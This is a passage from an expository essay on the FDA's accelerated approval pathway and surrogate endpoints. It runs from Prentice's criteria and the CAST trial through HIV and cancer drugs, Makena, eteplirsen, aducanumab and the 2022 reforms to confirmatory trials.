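P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*)

The first condition means that once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't help us predict the risk of death any better. The treatment's whole effect on survival has to pass through the surrogate. The second condition means that the surrogate is of some use in predicting death. This condition is much easier to meet, and it is what people usually mean when they call a surrogate well correlated with the outcome.

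Suppose that a cancer drug shrinks tumours in 40% of patients, against 10% on the old treatment. With either treatment, 70% of patients whose tumours shrink survive the year, and 40% of the rest do. Both conditions hold, and one-year survival rises from 43% to 52%:

Old treatment: (0.1 × 70%) + (0.9 × 40%) = 43%

New drug: (0.4 × 70%) + (0.6 × 40%) = 52%

Now suppose that the drug is also toxic, and takes ten percentage points off the survival of everyone who receives it:

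New drug, with toxicity: (0.4 × 60%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 42%

The drug shrinks as many tumours as before, yet patients who take it do slightly worse than those on the old treatment. The first condition has failed, but the second still holds because within each group the patients whose tumours shrink live longer. A researcher who looked only at treated patients would see a strong link between shrinkage and survival and could not detect the problem.

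A surrogate is good or bad only for a particular comparison of treatments. In Prentice's example, if a school programme gets people to smoke less, that is reasonable evidence that it will prevent lung cancer, but smoking habits don't show whether a vitamin pill prevents it. A surrogate that worked for one class of drugs may therefore fail for another.

The first condition is also hard to check, because it requires trials that record both the surrogate and the true outcome, which are the long trials the surrogate was supposed to replace. Evidence from a similar drug can help, and the FDA had AZT studies to consult when it judged CD4 counts for ddI. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates. He cited a large American trial that improved participants' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

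In 1996 Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, two American biostatisticians, sorted the failures by cause in a set of diagrams that the Washington slides reprint. Sometimes the surrogate is a by-product of the disease and not a step on the way to harm, so correcting it achieves nothing, just as lowering a fever does not cure the infection. Sometimes the disease does its damage along several routes and the drug blocks only the one that the surrogate reflects. A drug can also act on the body in ways unrelated to the disease, as in the toxic example above. These three failures let bad or useless drugs through. In the fourth, the drug helps through a route that the surrogate does not reflect, so a useful treatment looks worthless and patients lose it.

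### The CAST trial

The best-known failure came three years before the rule. People often develop extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

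The researchers first gave every patient a drug to see whether it suppressed their irregular heartbeats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), it did in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by that March, and only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. This makes CAST an unusually clean test of a surrogate, because the trial's results could not be due to a drug that had failed to suppress the beats.

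The trial used three drugs, and the researchers stopped two of them, encainide and flecainide, in 1989 because too many patients were dying. The final analysis, summarised in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, covers 432 patients on encainide and 425 on its placebo, and 323 on flecainide and 318 on its placebo. The deaths over an average of ten months, combined for both drugs, were as follows.

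| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

For every 21 patients who took one of the drugs, about one died who would have lived on placebo. Most of the extra deaths came from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Prentice's first condition had failed badly. If the extra beats had only been a by-product of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have had no effect on deaths. The drugs must have done harm in some other way, which the researchers still had not identified in 1991.

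A smaller trial could easily have missed the difference in deaths. With 100 patients in each group, the same death rates would produce about eight deaths in one group and three or four in the other, a gap that could be due to chance. Looking for warning signs short of death would not have helped either, since fainting, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal events were equally common in both groups.

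These drugs were approved before the expedited lane existed. CAST is relevant here because it revealed a hazard that no stricter reading of the surrogate would have caught. The drugs succeeded completely on the measure that a quick approval would have relied on. The FDA knew this and cited the trial in the 1992 rule, along with heart-failure drugs that made the heart pump more blood but shortened lives, and osteoporosis treatments that made bones denser without preventing fractures. It concluded that surrogates should be used with care and backed by a confirmatory trial, but that they were still worth the risk for patients with few other options.

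### What the lane achieved

Early approval mostly worked out for HIV drugs. In December 1995 the FDA approved saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, in 97 days. The following March it approved indinavir in 42 days. According to FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS*, stavudine (d4T) went from accelerated approval in June 1994 to full approval in December 1995. Further results from the same trial had confirmed a modest benefit for ddI within about a year.

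The record on ddC is worse. Harrington writes that its maker, Roche, never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised, and that in 1993 another trial found ddC with AZT no better than AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT. His account is not neutral, because he was a campaigner who had fought Roche for years. Although he did not oppose the expedited lane, in June 1994 his organisation and three others asked the FDA not to invite an early application for saquinavir, which fewer than 300 people had then taken, none for as long as six months. Many fellow activists were furious. Roche later expanded one of its main trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000, and in May 1996 it reported that saquinavir, combined with an older drug, prolonged the lives of people with advanced disease.

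Abbott tested ritonavir, another protease inhibitor, against a placebo while letting everyone in the trial take whichever older drugs they liked. Harrington reports that ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. The FDA gave it full approval for those patients on 1 March 1996, twelve days before indinavir got accelerated approval on surrogate evidence. When a disease kills quickly and a drug works well, a trial that measures deaths can be about as fast as one that measures a surrogate such as cell counts. Surrogates save the most time in slow diseases, where it may take years to learn whether they correctly predicted how patients would fare.

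The FDA granted 52 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2001, and 44 of them eventually became full approvals, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. That is a good record, but about two-thirds of the approvals were for infectious diseases, chiefly HIV. Because many of the drugs treated the same disease and were approved on a few closely studied surrogates, the record is weaker evidence about surrogates for other diseases.

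Later successes included cancer drugs. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, name imatinib, a leukaemia drug from 2001, as one of the revolutionary treatments that patients got early. They cite Merck's estimate that its drug pembrolizumab, which helps the immune system attack tumours, reached patients about three years sooner because of the lane. They also cite a study which found that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months per patient.

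It is harder to say how much time the lane saves in general. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* estimates that it saved about 4.5 years for non-cancer drugs approved between 1992 and 2018. The same study found that one in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, and that the agency often had to add its most serious kind of safety warning after approval.

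For cancer drugs, researchers have usually measured the wait between accelerated and full approval. An FDA review of the years to 2010, reported by Medical Xpress (2011), found a median wait of 3.9 years for the 26 of 47 uses in which later trials had confirmed a benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval* found 3.1 years in a larger group that runs to 2022. But the wait equals the time saved only if the company would have finished its confirmatory trial at the same time without early approval. If the company slows its trial once the drug is on sale, the wait is longer than the time saved.

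Another way to estimate the time saved is to compare total development times, and by that measure the advantage nearly disappears. *Accelerated approval of cancer drugs* found a median of 7.3 years for 19 drugs that used the lane and 7.2 years for 32 that did not. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, told The Cancer Letter that the agency's internal data put the accelerated drugs at 6.1 years, about a year less than the others. Neither comparison is decisive, because the two groups contained different drugs, and nobody knows how long the accelerated ones would have taken on the ordinary route. A saving of one to four years seems a fair guess for a drug that turns out to work, while approving an ineffective drug earlier only gives patients longer to take it.

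### The statute of 1997

Until 1997 the expedited lane existed only under the FDA's own regulation. In 1992, three comments on the proposed regulation argued that the agency had no authority to require trials after approval, and another suggested asking Congress to change the law. The agency answered that its existing powers were enough.

In November 1997 the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act removed the doubt by writing accelerated approval into statute. It also created fast track. BIO's *The Need for the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2022), a factsheet from the biotechnology industry's trade association, notes that only part of the 1992 regulations became law. That part included their central test, and the U.S. Code's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions* still requires that a surrogate be "reasonably likely to predict clinical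 benefit". Congress left the FDA to decide how likely that has to be.

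## How the drug lane widened, 1997 to 2021

When the FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, it dismissed the fear that surrogate endpoints would become the normal route to market. Most new drugs still don't use accelerated approval, so the agency was right in that narrow sense. But it had other ways to speed up drugs, and Congress kept adding more until most new drugs used at least one.

*Trends in utilization of FDA expedited drug development and approval programs, 1987-2014* (Kesselheim, Wang and colleagues, 2015) examined 774 drugs and counted their use of priority review, fast track, accelerated approval and the orphan designation, which gives companies financial incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases. The average new drug had 0.53 of these in 1987 and 1.72 in 2014. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020) found that 48 of the 59 new drugs of 2018,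 or 81%, had used at least one expedited programme. This share varies from year to year and had already reached 75% in 2005, so longer periods are more reliable. RAPS's *Do FDA's Reforms Need Reforming*, a summary of the same research, gives 48% for 1986 to 1996 and 64% for 2008 to 2018.

The FDA's own staff found much the same. Monge, Sigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Use of US Food and Drug Administration Expedited Drug Development and Review*, counted each approved use of a new drug separately and left out the orphan designation. The share of these uses with at least one expedited programme rose from 42% in 2008 to 75% in 2021. Companies used the four programmes very unevenly over the period.

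| Programme | What it changes | Share of 581 approved uses, 2008 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority review | The FDA's deadline | 57% |
| Fast track | Contact with the FDA during development | 35% |
| Breakthrough therapy (from 2012) | Intensive advice from senior FDA staff | 20% |
| Accelerated approval | The evidence needed before sale | 14% |

Only accelerated approval formally changes what a company must show before it can sell the drug, so the 81% cited earlier exaggerates how far the standard of evidence fell. Still, the share of new drugs supported by at least two pivotal trials (the main studies behind an application) fell from 81% in 1995 to 1997 to 53% in 2015 to 2017. The 1997 act had made this easier by letting the FDA accept one good trial backed by other evidence. The median number of patients studied barely changed.

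Patients may also have gained less time than the programmes' names suggest. The FDA's reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017, but the total time from first permission to test a drug on people to its approval was still about eight years. The testing must therefore have got longer.

HIV drugs dominated accelerated approval at first, but cancer drugs made up more than 80% of the total from 2010 to 2020 (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*). Smaller numbers of drugs for genetic, autoimmune and neurological diseases followed, and some of these caused the fiercest arguments.

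### Why more drugs qualified

A shift toward drugs for rare diseases explains part of the growth. The share of new drugs with an orphan designation rose from 18% in 1984–1995 to 41% in 2008–2018, and many rare diseases are serious and have no good treatment. More drugs could therefore have met the criteria without anyone applying them more loosely.

Kesselheim and colleagues tried to test this by separating the first drug in each class from later ones, which are less likely to be a big advance. The share that used at least one programme rose only among the later drugs. The test is rough, because the second drug in a class can be much better than the first. But the researchers also noted that in 2008 the FDA gave priority review to Latisse, a treatment for sparse eyelashes, a generous decision that is hard to explain by changes in medicine.

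Congress also created new ways for drugs to enter the expedited lane. The 1992 law on company fees and review deadlines expires every five years, and both the companies and the agency need it renewed, which makes each renewal a convenient bill for adding other changes. The 1997 renewal created fast track. The 2007 renewal created vouchers for companies that develop a drug for a neglected tropical disease. A company can use its voucher to get priority review for a different drug, or sell it to another company, so a drug can get priority review without offering any advance of its own. In 2012 Congress opened fast track to antibiotics and antifungal drugs for serious infections, whether or not they addressed an unmet need. It also told the FDA to consider how severe and rare a disease is, and whether patients have alternatives, when deciding on accelerated approval.

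*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* covers 1,355 products approved between 1980 and 2022. More than half benefited from a route or designation that required neither meeting an unmet need nor improving on existing treatment.

The 2012 act's main addition was the breakthrough therapy designation, for drugs whose early results in patients suggest a substantial improvement over available treatments. The Medicine Maker's *Too Fast and Furious* reports that the designation's creators had only a handful of drugs in mind. In the first two years, companies made 250 requests and the FDA granted 68. By 2014, 22% of new drugs had the designation, according to *The Potential Benefit of Expedited Development and Approval Programs in Precision Medicine*. Four of the first dozen or so to reach the market treated the same disease, chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, and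 Kesselheim doubted that one disease could have had four true breakthroughs so quickly. The criterion allows this because it compares each drug with available treatments, so four similar drugs can all qualify even if they are hardly better than one another.

The fees grew from an average of $66 million a year in 1993 to 1997 to $820 million a year in 2013 to 2017. By 2018 they paid about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs. These totals alone can't show that companies bought leniency. Researchers have more directly studied the deadlines that came with the money.

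### Approvals just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suspected that reviewers hurried when a deadline was close. In March 2008 he and two colleagues published a comparison of drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before its deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% had a safety problem, compared with 3% of the others.

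Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA could not reproduce these numbers and had pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said that the agency's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives his corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005, in which 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had a safety problem, against 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of disputed warnings could change the result substantially.

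Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's data were approved in that window, so the two sides were evidently counting different things.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested the question again with 337 drugs. They first showed that the deadlines had changed when the FDA approved drugs. Approvals clustered in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth after Congress and the agency moved it to ten. After adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the drug, the company's experience and whether the drug had priority review, they found that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9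 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second estimate is very imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with anything from about 1.5 to 32.

The team suggests this happens because deadlines hurt the last stage of a review. Reviewers consult outside advisers and settle the wording of the label near the end, and some FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing to finish labels. But hard cases take longer, so more of them would still be open near the deadline even if nobody hurried, and they may well be the riskier drugs.

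Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, reject the finding altogether in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they considered clear errors and adding factors that Carpenter's team had left out, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant".

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by a different group of researchers, partly supports Carpenter. It followed drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that later safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs approved close to the deadline, and also among those with accelerated approval. Yet drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer events than the rest, which fits the idea that easy cases go through quickly. A link between deadlines and safety problems seems likely, but how much of it comes from haste is still unclear.

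Carpenter and colleagues found the same deadline effect on safety in priority and standard reviews, and priority review itself had no clear effect on boxed warnings or withdrawals. If haste is the cause, closing the expedited lane would not solve the problem.

### Safety warnings after approval

Mostaghim and colleagues studied the labels of 382 drugs approved since 1997, 135 of them through an expedited programme. They were able to match 96 of the expedited drugs, each with an ordinary drug of the same class that the FDA had approved within three years of it. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* reports that the expedited drugs had 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, compared with 0.68 for the others.

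Changes to the two most serious parts of the label, the boxed warning and the list of people who should not take the drug, were 48% more frequent. *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals* (Doshi, 2017) gives an uncertainty range of 7% to 106%, so the true difference might be trivial or a doubling.

Expedited drugs tend to treat sicker patients, for whom doctors accept more toxicity, and pairing drugs by class only partly corrects for this. Doctors and officials may also watch a new kind of drug more closely and find more problems. A label change means somebody has noticed a hazard, which is better than the hazard going unnoticed. The harm depends on how many people took the drug before the warning appeared, which label counts don't measure.

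Safety problems with the leukaemia drug ponatinib emerged fairly soon. The drug received accelerated approval in 2012, but the approval was suspended a year later because the drug was proving less safe than it had looked. It returned within months for fewer patients and with a stronger warning. For cancer drugs in general, *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compared the first report of each trial with a later update and found that early reports tend to understate how much worse a drug's side effects are than those of the comparison treatment. Waiting for more data would therefore narrow the uncertainty and, on average, make the drugs' side effects look worse.

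### How many cancer drugs proved themselves

In 2019 Bishal Gyawali and colleagues reviewed 93 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval by 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer in 19 of them, or 20%. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* divides the same 19 by the 87 uses still on the market, which gives 22%.

The other four-fifths may still have been useful, since some trials were unfinished and many were not designed to measure survival. In 39 of the 93 cases, the confirmatory trial again used a surrogate, and in 19 of those it was the same surrogate as before. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found this pattern in a sample of 38 drugs, 23 of which had confirmatory trials that all relied on surrogates. A second trial of that kind can show that the first result wasn't due to chance, but not that shrinking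 the tumour helps the patient.

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses approved from 2013 to 2017, each followed for at least five years. Twenty of the 46 (43%) had shown an improvement in either survival or quality of life. The FDA had nonetheless given full approval to 29, while companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still waiting after a median of 6.3 years.

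The gap between 20 and 29 comes from what the FDA accepted as confirmation. Of all 48 conversions to full approval between 2013 and 2023, the FDA based 19 on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on tumour shrinkage, with or without data on how long it lasted. It granted the remaining one despite a negative trial.

There are fair reasons for using progression-free survival. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug, or to another, once their cancer grows, which can hide a real effect on survival. A survival trial in a slow-growing cancer may also take many years. But Liu and colleagues took quality of life into account too, and a drug that delays tumour growth without lengthening life should make patients feel better if it is to be worth taking.

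In 30 of the 48 conversions, the full approval was for a different use from the original one, often for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. A trial of the new use may bring a useful drug to more people, but it can leave unanswered whether the drug helps the patients it was first approved for.

### Late confirmatory trials

Confirmatory trials often ran late, as one commenter on the 1992 rule had predicted. In *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) checked 177 trials that the agency had required for approvals between 2012 and July 2021. Companies had a median of 3.5 years to complete them. By September 2021, 100 trials had finished or fallen due, and 54 of those were late.

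Of the 54 late trials, 27 had since met the requirement, typically a year after the deadline. Another 24 were unfinished and had overrun by a median of 1.8 years. In the remaining 3 cases, companies had withdrawn the drug's approval. The late trials included 39 of the 84 cancer trials and 15 of the 16 others. The high rate outside cancer depends heavily on one field, because 14 of those 16 trials were for blood disorders and 13 of the 14 were late.

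Staff at the drug company Amgen reached a much milder verdict in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Of the 30 unconfirmed approvals that were at least 3.2 years old, the median time to full approval, they judged 22 to be on time and only 3 "delinquent". But 12 of the 22 were on time only under a revised timetable. Their count also leaves out trials that finished late, which make up half the late trials in Deshmukh and colleagues' study.

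A trial can be slow through nobody's fault, for example because the disease is rare, and neither count distinguishes these trials from neglected ones.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011, based mainly on a trial of 463 women in which 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier, so the agency accepted later births as a stand-in for healthier babies and required a larger study. Makena's maker initially asked for $1,500 a dose for a hormone that pharmacists had been mixing for around $15.

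The confirmatory trial, called PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women, most of them outside the United States. As the FDA had foreseen in 1992, few American women wanted to risk a placebo when their doctor could prescribe the drug. The trial was under way when the drug was approved, but its results did not come out until 2019. The drug had made no difference: 11% of the women who took it gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and their babies were no less likely to die or have serious complications.

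The company argued correctly that the women in PROLONG had been at lower risk than those in the first trial. In PROLONG, 22% of the placebo group gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% in the first trial. But 55% was oddly high even for women with a previous premature birth, so the first trial may have overstated the drug's benefit.

In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawing Makena. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA ordered the drug off the market in April 2023, four years after the trial had failed and twelve after approval. The withdrawal procedure, which was meant to be quick under the 1992 rule, took two and a half years from proposal to order.

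Outside cancer, drugs were rarely withdrawn for a failed trial. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identified eight uses approved by 2018 that had a confirmatory trial that failed to show a benefit. Only one, an antibiotic combination, was withdrawn for that reason, after more than eleven years on the market. Three others received full approval because different trials succeeded.

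### Eteplirsen and the drugs that followed it

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot make enough working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most need a wheelchair by their early teens and die young. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, lets cells skip a faulty stretch of the gene and produce a shortened form of the protein. It suits about 13% of patients.

Sarepta's main trial had 12 boys. In April 2016 an FDA advisory committee heard hours of testimony from patients and parents, many of them certain the drug was working, then voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not support accelerated approval. The agency asked for more measurements of dystrophin. In 12 boys from another study, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks.

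The FDA's reviewers thought this was far too little to predict a benefit. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, disagreed and decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, appealed. According to his written appeal, Woodcock had also argued that Sarepta needed to raise money and might otherwise be unable to keep studying such drugs. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, left the decision with Woodcock, and the agency approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

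The dispute was over how large an effect on the surrogate has to be before it is "reasonably likely" to help patients. The statute had not changed, and the surrogate did measure what the drug was supposed to do. Once the FDA had answered that question for one drug, the next company could cite the answer. In August 2019 the FDA turned down Sarepta's second drug of this type, golodirsen, over infections and signs of kidney damage in animals. Sarepta appealed, and the FDA approved golodirsen that December. The agency then approved viltolarsen, from a Japanese company, in 2020 and Sarepta's casimersen in 2021, each because it raised dystrophin.

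The confirmatory results have been poor. In May 2024 viltolarsen's maker reported that boys on the drug had not improved significantly more than boys on placebo in how fast they could stand up from the floor. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that golodirsen and casimersen had also failed. It had tested both against placebo in one trial of about 225 boys for almost two years. Boys on the drugs climbed four steps very slightly faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sarepta blamed disruption during the pandemic and said it would ask for full approval anyway.

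Neither trial included eteplirsen. The FDA had wanted the drug's confirmatory study finished by 2021, but Sarepta began it only in 2020 and designed it to compare higher doses with the approved one. The study has no placebo group, so if all the doses do equally well, the results won't show whether they all work or none does.

The families' case for early approval sometimes gets too little weight. A nine-year-old boy with Duchenne can't wait for a five-year trial, and the known side effects of eteplirsen are mild compared with the disease. But the families wanted a drug that worked, and nine years after the first approval, trials of three later drugs in the class had not shown that any of the three did.

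### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, an antibody from the company Biogen, removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large, identical trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Once later data were included, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high dose had not helped.

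Biogen applied for ordinary approval. On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to rely on the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members said no, and one was uncertain. The agency's statistical reviewer opposed approval. At the meeting, FDA officials told the committee that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate.

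In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab through the accelerated lane, with amyloid as the surrogate. The committee never had the chance to discuss using amyloid this way. The approval widened the lane in a way that a count of programmes would not show, because the drug entered it after running into trouble in full review. Drugs ordinarily enter the lane because the outcomes that matter will take too long to measure, but Biogen had already measured them in two large trials and got contradictory results.

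The FDA at first approved aducanumab for everyone with Alzheimer's, though the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. About a third of patients on the high dose had developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year. The FDA gave the company nine years to complete a confirmatory trial, and *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* mentions that deadline as a reason for the new scrutiny of how long companies get to finish such trials.

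Three members of the committee resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote several of the studies described above. The counts in those studies rest mostly on public records that anyone can check, but he is not a neutral observer of the lane. In written testimony to Congress, Ramachandran (2022), a physician and policy researcher at Yale, argued that the approval had exposed much older problems at the FDA.

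In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. That decision, not one by the FDA, kept most patients from taking it. In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked.

The evidence for amyloid as a surrogate has grown stronger since then. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a large trial and won full approval in 2023. The FDA's defenders can reasonably say that relying on the surrogate was not foolish. But lecanemab's success does not settle whether aducanumab worked, because a surrogate can predict benefit for one drug and not for another. Many neurologists also doubt that patients would notice an effect the size of lecanemab's.

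### What patients gained from early access

Supporters of the lane point first to the drugs that worked. Writing for the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, Collins, Stewart and colleagues (2021) say in *Expedited Development Programs at the Food and Drug Administration* that the programmes have brought treatments to patients faster than the traditional process. The unchanged eight-year total for all drugs is hard to reconcile with that claim, but an average can hide large time savings for particular drugs.

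Naci and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure the gain. They estimated that about 179,000 people insured by Medicare took cancer drugs for 90 newly approved uses between accelerated approval and either full approval or withdrawal, up to the end of 2020. These patients would otherwise have had to wait. By the end of 2022 they had gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each. Three approvals produced 68% of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. More than half of the patients took a drug for a use that has not been shown to prolong life.

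The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained was $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. The study counts only survival, so it leaves out any benefit to patients who felt better without living longer, as well as the suffering from side effects. Like the earlier estimates of time saved, it assumes that companies would have finished their confirmatory trials on the same date without early approval.

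Defenders of the expedited lane also argue that withdrawals count in its favour. If the FDA admits drugs on uncertain evidence, some must fail, and an agency that never had to withdraw one would probably be turning away good drugs. The FDA approved gemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug, in 2000 through every expedited programme then available. The drug left the market in 2010 after later trials found no benefit and more deaths. In 2017 the FDA approved it again at a lower dose, after new trials showed it could help.

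But the argument depends on withdrawals being quick, and ten years is a long time to sell a drug that is killing some of its users. Liu and colleagues report that the time to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Some of that fall must be an illusion, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to leave the market by 2023. The slowest withdrawals among recent approvals have yet to happen. About 30,000 of the Medicare patients, or 17%, took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn.

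If the lane had admitted only nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for those three uses, it would have kept two-thirds of the years gained and avoided most of the failures. The FDA could not have identified these three with certainty beforehand, but it could have learned sooner which of the other 87 were worth keeping if more confirmatory trials had measured survival and finished on time.

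## Reform and still faster drug reviews, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, after the uproar over aducanumab, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, part of a large spending law, to repair accelerated approval. The act didn't change which drugs qualify, but it gave the FDA more control over what companies do afterward. In June 2025 the agency's new commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a far faster lane that Congress had not asked for.

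### What the statute changed

Since 1992 the FDA had expected a company's confirmatory trial to be under way by the time of approval. Under the amended U.S. Code, it can now require this. The agency must also set conditions for the trial by the date of approval, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. If it decides that a drug needs no confirmatory trial, it must publish the reason.

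Companies now have to report on their trials at least every 180 days instead of once a year, and the U.S. Code requires the FDA to publish the information promptly and in searchable form. The agency turned down a proposal for a public list of late companies in 1992, but the published information should let anyone compile one.

The act also set out a shorter process for withdrawing a drug, for instance when the confirmatory trial fails or the company neglects the trial. The FDA must give the company notice, an explanation, a meeting and a chance to appeal in writing, and it must answer public comments. An advisory committee meets only if the company asks for one and no committee has already considered the matter. The process does not include a formal hearing like the one Makena's maker obtained.

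Companies have fought only three proposed withdrawals, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. The FDA took 11 months to end the use of bevacizumab for breast cancer and 30 months to remove Makena. Under the new procedure, it took seven months for Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma. That is far faster than for Makena but not much faster than for bevacizumab, and it is a single case.

Most withdrawals never get that far, because companies usually agree when the FDA asks, but the agency has to ask first. Confirmatory trials of Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease, failed to show a benefit in 2024, and some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data, partly because patients on Ocaliva had done better than untreated patients in ordinary medical records. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems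 and asked the company to withdraw the drug, which it did.

### When a trial counts as under way

FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (January 2025) sets three conditions for considering a trial underway. The trial must have a completion date consistent with diligent work, the company's progress and plans must give enough assurance that it will finish on time, and enrolment must have begun. Patients who enrol in a small opening phase to settle the dose do not count towards the enrolment condition.

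The company proposes benchmarks, such as the number of patients recruited or hospitals taking part, and the FDA checks them before it approves the drug. If the agency expects patients to avoid the trial once they can buy the drug, it may demand full enrolment first. It also encourages companies to run a single trial, in which an early analysis of the surrogate supports accelerated approval and the trial then continues until it can show whether patients benefit.

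The FDA may waive the requirement for some rare diseases, or when a trial depends on a future event such as an outbreak. A company that misses a benchmark can still get approval if the agency accepts its reasons. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?* (2025) objected that the guidance leaves much room for interpretation. It does, since enrolment is the only condition with a plain yes or no answer, and a handful of patients would meet it. But a fixed minimum number of patients would be hard to choose for diseases that range from lung cancer to conditions that affect a few hundred people. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

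### Whether confirmatory trials got faster

The best evidence for the new requirement predates it. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, covered 166 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had full approval, companies had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still waiting. Among the 102, the median wait for full approval was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial had started when the FDA granted accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it had not.

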